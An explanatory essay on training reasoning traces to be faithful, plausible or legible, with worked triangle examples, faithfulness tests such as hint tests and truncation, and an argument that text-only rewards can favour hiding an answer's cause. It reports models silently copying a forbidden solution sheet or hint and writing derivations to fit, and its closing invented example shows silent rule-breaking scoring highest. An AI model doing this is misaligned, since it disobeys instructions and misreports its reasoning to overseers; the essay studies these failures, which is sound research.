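# Training AI reasoning to be faithful, plausible or legible: three different targets

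## What faithful, plausible and legible reasoning are

Many current large language models write out some working before they answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A student might read a trace to learn the method, a customer to decide whether to believe the answer, and an investigator to find out why the model gave it. Developers can train a model to write traces that are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answer; plausible, meaning they convince people; or legible, meaning people can easily read and check them. A trace can do well on one of these and badly on another, so it matters which one the training rewards.

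### How models learn to write traces

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Later stages shape how it uses that ability. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the output they want, such as maths problems with worked solutions, and train the model to reproduce them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) recounts that general-purpose models already reason step by step when prompted, and that fine-tuning on written-out reasoning strengthens this tendency.

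Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions for the model to copy. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics the rule can be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key, so how the working reads has no direct effect on the score. Roytburg and colleagues point out that such training optimises reasoning traces largely for a correct final answer.

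Most requests have no answer key. Developers then show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict the choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response as input and outputs a score, and it stands in for the human judge from then on. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

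P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Preference optimisation trains a model to produce responses that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. One method is reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the reward. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop. For example, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, had a model write ten responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the model towards the top response and away from the bottom one. They also used best-of-N, which doesn't train the model but has it write N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

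A model that trains hard on any score can drift into odd text that happens to score well. To hold it back, developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The training objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ reference model)

The reference is normally the same model before this stage. The penalty is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and the number β sets how strongly the penalty counts against drift. The penalty favours text that resembles the old text, whether or not the old text was an honest account of anything.

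### A problem with its solution in view

Suppose a user asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. By Pythagoras, the third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. Now suppose the prompt also has a sheet of solved exercises above the question, one of which is this same triangle with its answer.

Ferreira and colleagues built a set-up of this kind, called "Math Book". Each prompt contained three problems, solutions to two of them, and an instruction not to use the solutions. One of the solutions was for the problem the model had to solve. The model could work out the answer itself, or copy it without saying so.

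Suppose that in the triangle case the model relies on the sheet and answers 30 cm. An experimenter can detect this reliance by replacing the triangle's solution with one from an unrelated exercise. The model then answers 34 cm, because without the right solution it adds 5 and 12 to get 17 for the third side. The sheet therefore accounts for the right answer, but the model could write quite different traces before giving that answer.

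### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions predate today's reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined two qualities of explanations of language-processing systems in general. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They listed readability as a separate quality, and complained that the field had no settled names for any of the three. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the first two terms to language models that explain themselves. They defined faithfulness in much the same way, but defined a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. This is slightly different, since a text can be coherent and still leave people unpersuaded.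 Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of plausibility matters more for training, because a reward model learns from what people chose.

Here is a trace for the triangle that is faithful and unconvincing:

> Third side is 5 + 12 = 17, so 34. But the sheet has this same triangle and gives 30. Not sure where I went wrong. Going with 30.

The geometry is wrong, and the only reason given for the answer is that someone else wrote it down. Few people would pick this response over a confident one, but it accurately reports what happened. A trace can count as faithful even if some of its steps contain factual or logical errors, according to the instructions for human labellers in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces labelled for faithfulness.

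The next one is convincing and unfaithful:

> Sides of 5 and 12 belong to one of the classic right triangles with whole-number sides. Its perimeter is 30 cm, which is a standard result.

This explanation sounds knowledgeable, and both sentences are true of triangles, but neither has anything to do with how the model arrived at 30.

It is easy to accidentally build a system that gives plausible but unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text justifying another model's decisions. It learns what good explanations sound like, but nothing makes its text reflect how the other model reached its decision. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it, and takes it for the model's actual reasons.

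They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility even when raters are asked about faithfulness. This seems right about the two triangle traces, since reading them does not show which one is accurate, and finding out required swapping the sheet. The argument also casts some doubt on the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*, whose annotators read the question, the trace and the answer, and treat gaps and contradictions as signs of unfaithfulness. They could easily label the muddled trace about the sheet unfaithful for those reasons.

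A careful reader can still sometimes catch an unfaithful trace. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case in which a model gave a triangle's longest side as 16, later used the correct value of 13, and never mentioned the change. The trace clearly left out some of the model's work. But a trace with no such slip may be just as unfaithful.

A faithful trace has to match the "true reasoning process", but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that this term had no standard definition. They added that every explanation simplifies, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and a strict yes-or-no standard would reject every explanation. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, assessed for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

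Barez and colleagues define a faithful trace more precisely, as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. A causal abstraction is a simplified causal picture, and a correct one gets the important causes right but may leave out the rest. Their definition has four conditions.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was idle.
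- **Causal dependence.** The answer has to hang on the stated reasoning, and not on some other factor that the reasoning covers for.
- **Completeness.** The trace discloses all the critical causes.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The "standard result" trace fails on dependence and completeness, because the answer came from the sheet and the trace does not mention it. Barez and colleagues say that the soundness condition is not strictly required, since the model may itself reason badly, but they then count all four conditions as jointly necessary. Dropping soundness seems better, because a faithful trace should include any mistakes in the model's reasoning.

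Unlike the explanations of 2020, a reasoning trace is written before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. In a long calculation, the model may do the calculation in the trace, which makes the trace part of the cause of the answer. But writing the trace first doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

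### Legibility has two senses

According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a reasoning trace is legible if the reader can understand it and faithful if it truly describes what the model was thinking. But researchers use "legible" in at least two senses, and Roytburg and colleagues complain about the inconsistency.

One sense of "legible" is readable, meaning that a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the word in this sense and has another language model rate the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 were among the models that scored above 99%.

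The other sense is checkability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call reasoning legible when it is clear and easy to check, so that a reader would spot any error in it. The "standard result" trace shows that reasoning can be very readable without being checkable. If its last number were changed to 32, it would read just as well, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake to a reader who did not already know the answer.

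Kirchner and colleagues make checkability precise with two roles. A prover π writes a solution π(x) to a problem x, and a verifier v either accepts it (1) or rejects it (0). Write correct(x, z) = 1 when solution z reaches the right answer to x, and 0 otherwise. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
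- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ of the same kind and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

So the verifier accepts the honest prover's solutions, all of which are right, and no prover of the same kind can get it to accept a wrong one. Soundness rules out appeals to a "standard result", because a verifier that accepts such an argument for 30 will also accept it for 32 from a dishonest prover. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues use approximate versions and train for them by setting provers and verifiers against each other. They also concede that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

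"Completeness" and "soundness" mean different things in the two literatures. In the causal account of faithfulness, a trace is complete if it discloses the causes of the answer and sound if its logic is good. In the prover-verifier account, both terms describe which solutions a verifier accepts, regardless of how the prover found them.

That omission makes room for a trace that is checkable and unfaithful:

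> The third side is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13 cm. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm each step. But without the sheet, the same model gives the third side as 17. It could have found the 13 by subtracting 5 and 12 from the 30 on the sheet and then written a derivation to fit, as in the trigonometry case.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their target allows this. In their terms, explainability means describing the prover's reasoning, whether or not it is correct, while legibility means that someone can verify a solution without considering how the prover reasoned. Either is possible without the other. They suggest that one model could reason in any way it likes to get the answer, while a second turns the result into a justification that people can check. Other training papers make a similar distinction. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance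 in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) distinguishes how much a model uses its reasoning from how comprehensible that reasoning is. *ReFIne* (2025) requires an interpretable trace to be well organised and easy to follow, and a faithful one to state every condition and all the material that influenced the solution, which would include the sheet.

Readability is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint made a difference, DeepSeek-R1, which had a near-perfect readability score, mentioned it 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. The readability test used other questions, and both models date from early 2025, but the gap between the readability and faithfulness scores is far too wide to use one as a measure of the other.

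The same problem appears at the level of single steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined a trace for a competition geometry problem with two similar moments of self-doubt. In one, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the set-up, and in the other, whether it had misplaced a particular point. They had the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times from before and after each step to estimate how much the step changed its chance of reaching its final answer. The first step did not change that chance, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps are easy to read, but their wording gives little sign of which one mattered.

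None of this means that the properties exclude each other. A trace for the triangle could have all of them:

> I got 34 cm, but the sheet above lists 30 cm for this triangle. A perimeter of 30 would make the third side 13. Since 5² + 12² = 169 = 13², the sheet is right and my value of 17 for that side was wrong. The perimeter is 30 cm.

The text is readable, the argument is checkable, and a reasonable person would believe it. Whether it is faithful depends on whether the model actually ran the check. Suppose the sheet had misprinted the figure as 32 cm. The third side would then have to be 15, and 15² is 225, so a model that runs the check would reject the figure. If the model copies 32 anyway, the line about squares had no effect on its answer.

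### Who needs which property

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer mostly has to rely on how plausible it seems, which helps only to the extent that plausible answers tend to be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Every explanation is false, but users would still do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking explanations accompany correct outputs. If training then made the wrong answers look just as plausible, users would lose this benefit and have no way of noticing.

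For some purposes, people just want a plausible explanation. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, 120. Showing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 helps the student more, whether or not the model multiplied anything.

Someone looking for errors needs reasoning they can check, and the Pythagoras trace is enough for that. The theorem holds no matter who uses it or why, so if every step is valid, the perimeter is 30 cm. An examiner can mark the answer just as well without knowing about the sheet.

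The same trace would badly mislead an auditor who asks why the model answered as it did. It suggests that the model can find the third side of a right triangle, which it cannot. It also suggests that a wrong entry on the sheet would do no harm, when the model may well copy it. Barez and colleagues use this triangle to describe a model that takes a false total of 32 cm from its prompt without mentioning the source. If the prompt said not to use the solutions, the trace also hides that the model disobeyed. The proof is evidence about triangles, but the auditor needs evidence about the model, and in particular about what it will do with the next prompt.

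Researchers disagree about which of these needs comes first when the stakes are high. Kirchner and colleagues say that correctness then matters more than understanding, while Agarwal and colleagues say that high-stakes uses are where faithfulness cannot be compromised. They probably disagree largely because they have different examples in mind. Kirchner and colleagues work on school mathematics, where a reader can check the answer from the written solution. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but actually relied on the number of days since the last appointment. A physician cannot check a risk estimate line by line, and has much less reason to believe it if the model did not use medically relevant facts.

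Many tasks fall between the sum and the risk estimate. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps a doctor verify this diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error that would affect other patients and would show up only if someone examined how the model really works.

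Auditors do not always need the whole causal story either, because their question is often narrow, such as whether the model used the sheet. Researchers call a trace monitorable to the extent that an observer can use it to predict a specified property of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be useful for this even when it leaves out much of the computation, as long as it includes the relevant part. The muddled trace that got the geometry wrong would meet this standard, but the Pythagoras trace would not.

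## How each property is measured

A rater can score plausibility or legibility from a single response. Scoring faithfulness usually requires running the model again with something changed in the prompt or the trace, to find out what the answer depended on.

### Plausibility

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate a response to a prompt or to choose the better of two responses. The result is an average rating or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one model's responses win. A reward model instead gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted win rate. A response that scores 5 has a predicted probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, of beating one that scores 3, and the probability is the same for scores of 105 and 103.

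People may prefer a response because its reasoning convinced them, because they already knew the answer, or because it was well laid out. A win rate does not separate these reasons, and neither does a reward model trained on the same choices.

### Legibility

Another language model can rate readability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. A legibility score of 0 means gibberish or the wrong language, and 4 means the user could follow everything. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A trace in the wrong language can get a 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step.

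They rated only hard problems that the model had solved. On an easy problem the answer may not depend on the trace, and on a failed one a low score might only reflect confused reasoning. To test the rater, they damaged good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

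Five models from 2025 scored 97% or more on legibility and 95% or more on coverage. Scores this high could reveal a later decline, but they barely distinguish the models from one another. Emmons and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores don't measure faithfulness.

Researchers measure checkability by showing people solutions already known to be right or wrong, without the answer key, and counting how many they judge correctly. Kirchner and colleagues also gave their human judges a time limit, which makes it harder for readers to solve the problem themselves. Right and wrong solutions need separate counts because, if 90% of the solutions are right, a reader who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

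### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their traces. When the pattern matched a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail, and accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36%.

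Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, used more direct hints, such as a professor's opinion or metadata containing the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed their design:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
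4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose traces acknowledge it. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of those 30 traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, were averages over all the types of hint it tested. When the hint was described as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude disclosed it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Traces that left hints out were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), however, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than models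 without reasoning training.

The 2026 rates are higher. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, up from 39% the year before. This increase is not good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the hosted copy of the model may have changed.

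The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a model told to select exactly one answer may just be keeping its reply short. Either way, a user who sees only the reply is much less likely to learn about the hint.

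Someone also has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Sending the traces that matched no phrase to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The gap between the last two classifiers depended heavily on the hint:

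| What the hint cites | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader's key | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond chance:

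κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the professor hints, the phrase search and panel accepted 97.3% of traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. The two classifiers agreed on about 56.5% of traces, but at those rates they would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the phrase search and panel accepted the trace and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it.

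Most of this is probably due to the difference between mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason. A trace might mention that a professor favours B, set this aside, and then present an argument for B as if that argument had determined the answer. A phrase search accepts that trace, so it never reaches the panel. The choice of classifier can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the phrase search and panel, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

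The hint test has other limits. Anthropic points out that its questions were not hard enough to require a reasoning trace, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid showing its real reasoning. The test also checks for only one planted cause, so a model that reports every hint could still leave out everything else that influenced its answer.

### Other changes to the prompt

The hint test is a type of counterfactual prompting, in which the experimenter changes the input and checks whether the explanation accounts for what the model then does. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) describes two versions by Atanasova and colleagues. In one, the researchers edited the input and looked at how the explanation changed. In the other, they built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and tested whether it led to the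 original prediction.

A counterfactual prompt that changes the triangle's two given sides to 6 cm and 8 cm would show that the Pythagoras trace is unfaithful. Anyone who believed the trace would expect the model to find a third side of 10 cm and answer 24 cm. But when the model has no solution to copy, it adds the two sides, so it would get 14 cm for the third side and answer 28 cm.

An auditor wants to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Testing whether a reasoning trace helps predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs comes close to this. But a trace that supports good predictions on those edits may still omit a cause that none of them changed.

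### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the trace rather than the prompt. They cut each trace short at every sentence boundary, starting before the first sentence, and had the model answer from what remained. They then compared each answer with the one the model gave after the full trace. If the answer stops changing early in the trace, the rest is post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

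The results form a curve, with the share of the trace kept on the horizontal axis and the share of matching answers on the vertical. Researchers usually summarize the curve by the area over it (AOC), which is 1 minus the area under it. A high AOC means the answer depends on late parts of the trace. For a 175-billion-parameter model, Lanham and colleagues found an AOC of 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on easy grade-school science questions. The model got 96% of the science questions right with or without a trace.

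Some later work plots accuracy instead of matches. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* does this at every 20% of the trace. Take two invented models:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy of model B | 85% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

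The area under each stretch of the curve is the average of its two end points times its width, 0.2. The AOC is then:

A: 1 − 0.2 × (0.35 + 0.475 + 0.625 + 0.775 + 0.875) = 1 − 0.62 = 0.38

B: 1 − 0.2 × (0.865 + 0.88 + 0.89 + 0.90 + 0.90) = 1 − 0.887 ≈ 0.11

Model A seems to need most of its trace, while model B could answer nearly as well before writing any of it. This gap is larger than it appears from the scores. Both models end at 90% accuracy, and a flat line at 90% already has an AOC of 0.10, so almost all of B's score comes from questions it gets wrong even with a full trace. A model that got every question wrong would get the maximum score of 1. Counting how often the answer from a partial trace matches the answer from the full trace avoids this problem, because the full trace always matches itself.

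Neither score shows whether the trace is faithful. Model A's answers may depend on a trace that omits why the model wrote it, such as an argument for a hinted option that leaves out the hint. Model B may compute the answer before writing a trace that accurately describes that computation. Lanham and colleagues accept both possibilities. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the second as a single earlier process that produces both the trace and the answer.

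The score also depends on the model's ability. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with no trace as with a full one. Beyond a certain size, larger models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues repeated this on three other model families and noticed that weak models often gave the same answer both times just because they favoured one letter. They corrected for this by dividing the share by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled.

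The corrected score closely tracked accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), up from 0.025 before the correction. So a model can look less faithful because it is more accurate, which may be true of the invented model B.

A cruder test replaces the whole trace with dots. *CASE* (2026) computes the score as the share of answers that change across 500 questions. Lanham and colleagues instead used dots to test whether a trace helps only by giving the model more room to compute. Adding dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the content of the trace matters.

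### Inserting mistakes

In another test by Lanham and colleagues, a separate model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which shows that it had used the altered sentence. 6% was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

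The AOC for this test ranged from 0.07 on the easy science questions to 0.52 on AQuA, and the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the truncation test. This is some evidence that both tests detect reliance on the trace.

That reliance may not always be desirable. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a hypothetical person whose voice is taken over by a machine. Asked which language people mostly speak in Paris, the person hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then regains control in time to give the final answer, "French." The test would count this correct answer as unfaithful because it does not rely on the stated reasoning.

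The objection is a good one for easy questions, where the model can detect errors in the text it is given. The model also gets the same score whether it writes that the previous line was wrong or silently ignores the error, although its trace is honest only in the first case.

Truncation and inserted mistakes also agree poorly with human labels of individual traces. On logic questions answered by four models, *FaithCoT-Bench* reports kappa values between −0.15 and 0.13 for truncation and between 0.06 and 0.30 for inserted mistakes, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. The labellers had only the text to judge from, so the poor agreement could come from errors in the tests, the labels or both.

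### Whether readers can tell which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace caused a later one. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B generated for 15 grade-school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a later target sentence. If the target sentence's meaning changed substantially, the deleted sentence counted as a cause.

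Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence, and showed how the target would begin if that cause were removed. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time according to the results section, or 42% according to the abstract. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%).

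In one question, the target sentence said that each sprint is 60 metres. Its cause, as the test defines it, was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Without the remark, the model wrote about what it should find first. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but the 60 metres still came from the problem. So the study is good evidence that people misjudge which sentence leads to another, but weaker evidence that they misjudge why a model gave its answer.

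### What an unmentioned hint shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They argue that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a vast, distributed computation into a few sentences. On this view, a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

Researchers gave hints to three small models, and at least 80% of the resulting traces failed the hint test in every setting. When they replaced the failing traces with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also ran an unlearning test on the failing traces, training the model to forget one reasoning step and checking whether the answer it gave without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a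 step that changed this answer when forgotten. A further analysis indicated that an unmentioned hint can still influence the answer partly through the trace.

These results show that the traces affected the answers, but not that they accurately reported the hint's influence. In the trigonometry case, the model worked backwards from the hinted 4 to write a derivation. Replacing that derivation with dots might well change the answer, but the derivation would still hide the fact that the 4 came from the hint.

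Zaman and Srivastava also tried sampling more responses. Suppose that n sampled responses adopt the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from the n mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With metadata or visual marks as the hint, more samples hardly helped. The paper infers that much of the failure to mention professors is incompleteness, since the model does sometimes mention them.

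Faithful@16 seems too generous. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, the score is about 0.84, yet someone who reads a single response has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't mention it.

The 2026 version of Barez and colleagues' paper accepts that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintains that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. It requires a trace to report only the critical causes, not every internal step, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the hint is critical. The test counts only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added, which makes it hard to call the hint a minor detail. A trace that omits the hint fails an auditor who wants to know about it, whether or not the omission is called unfaithful.

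Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that a 39% hint score does not mean that 39% of a model's reasoning is faithful. They also warn that developers who train on the score may get models that mention hints without becoming more faithful in other ways.

Looking inside the model has not settled the argument. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that researchers treat as concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. Then they removed the shared features and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

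Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Across five models, the overlap was generally high, but it predicted Δp poorly. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect. Some of the features that drove the answer corresponded to concepts absent from the trace. Like the unlearning test, the method covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it leaves out cases where the trace changed the answer.

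## Why a reward that reads only the text can miss or punish faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness run the model a second time with something changed, but training rewards usually don't. A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, and an answer-key check uses only the answer. Such a reward is text-only, meaning that it is a function R(x, t, y) of only the prompt x, the trace t and the answer y.

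### Equal text earns equal reward

Write π(t, y | x) for the probability that a model π responds to prompt x with trace t and answer y. The model's expected reward on that prompt is:

J(π) = Σ π(t, y | x) × R(x, t, y)

The sum runs over all possible traces and answers. It depends only on each text's probability and score, so two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities earn the same expected reward. They also get the same KL penalty, because it depends on the same probabilities.

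Suppose two models answer the triangle question with the Pythagoras trace. One squares 5 and 12, adds the squares and takes the root as it writes. The other copies 30 from the sheet and writes the derivation to fit. The two texts are identical, so any judge who reads only the text must give them the same score, even an expert mathematician with unlimited time.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the same point with two causal graphs. In one, the prompt produces the reasoning, which produces the answer. In the other, the prompt determines the answer, and the model writes the reasoning afterwards. Both graphs can generate the same distribution of prompts, reasoning and answers, which makes them "observationally equivalent". The paper criticizes the practice of collecting a model's own reasoning as training data whenever it ends in a right answer, which also can't distinguish the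 two cases.

Some parts of faithfulness are easier to see in the text than others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) requires a faithful trace to be sufficient, complete and necessary. A trace is sufficient if someone who reads it can predict the answer, complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Another model can estimate sufficiency just by reading the trace. But it can't observe necessity that way, because the transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the trace were different.

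The equal-text argument applies to what the models write on the training prompts when nobody interferes. The two triangle models behave differently once someone swaps the sheet. If they also matched on every altered prompt and every altered trace, the tests in the previous section could not tell them apart either, and only examining their internal activity might.

The argument also doesn't apply where the texts differ. A trace that concludes 30 before an answer of 34 is suspicious, and a text-only reward can penalise it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) takes roughly this approach with models that reason in text before taking a physical action. It identifies a condition that every trace must meet if it mediates the action, and rewards a relaxed version of that condition because directly optimising the results of interventions on the traces is generally impractical.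 This screens out some unfaithful traces, but a trace can meet the condition and still be unfaithful.

### When the reward selects against faithful traces

A reward that scores a faithful model and an unfaithful one equally does not favour the unfaithful one. For a reward to favour the unfaithful model, three conditions must all hold.

For a reward model to punish faithfulness, it must penalise mention of the answer's true cause. Ferreira and colleagues scored responses to their "Math Book" problems, where the prompt includes a solution the model is told not to use. The reward model gave correct responses higher scores than wrong ones, but among the correct responses it gave lower scores to those that admitted using the solution. This is a reasonable way to enforce the instruction if the responses can be taken at face value, but it can only penalise violations disclosed in the response.

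The cause must also be able to affect the answer without appearing in the trace. If a model could use the sheet only by writing "the sheet gives 30", penalizing that sentence would also discourage using the sheet. In the hint tests, models regularly switch to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, so this condition often holds.

Finally, reinforcement learning can teach silent use only if some of the model's attempts include it, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. The reward also has to outweigh the KL penalty.

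### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model answers maths problems with a sheet of solutions in its prompt that it is told not to use. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and admitting to using the sheet subtracts 0.5. The model is right 95% of the time with the sheet and 60% of the time without it. Its average reward is therefore 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 if it uses the sheet and admits it, 0.95 if it uses the sheet silently, and 0.60 if it doesn't use the sheet.

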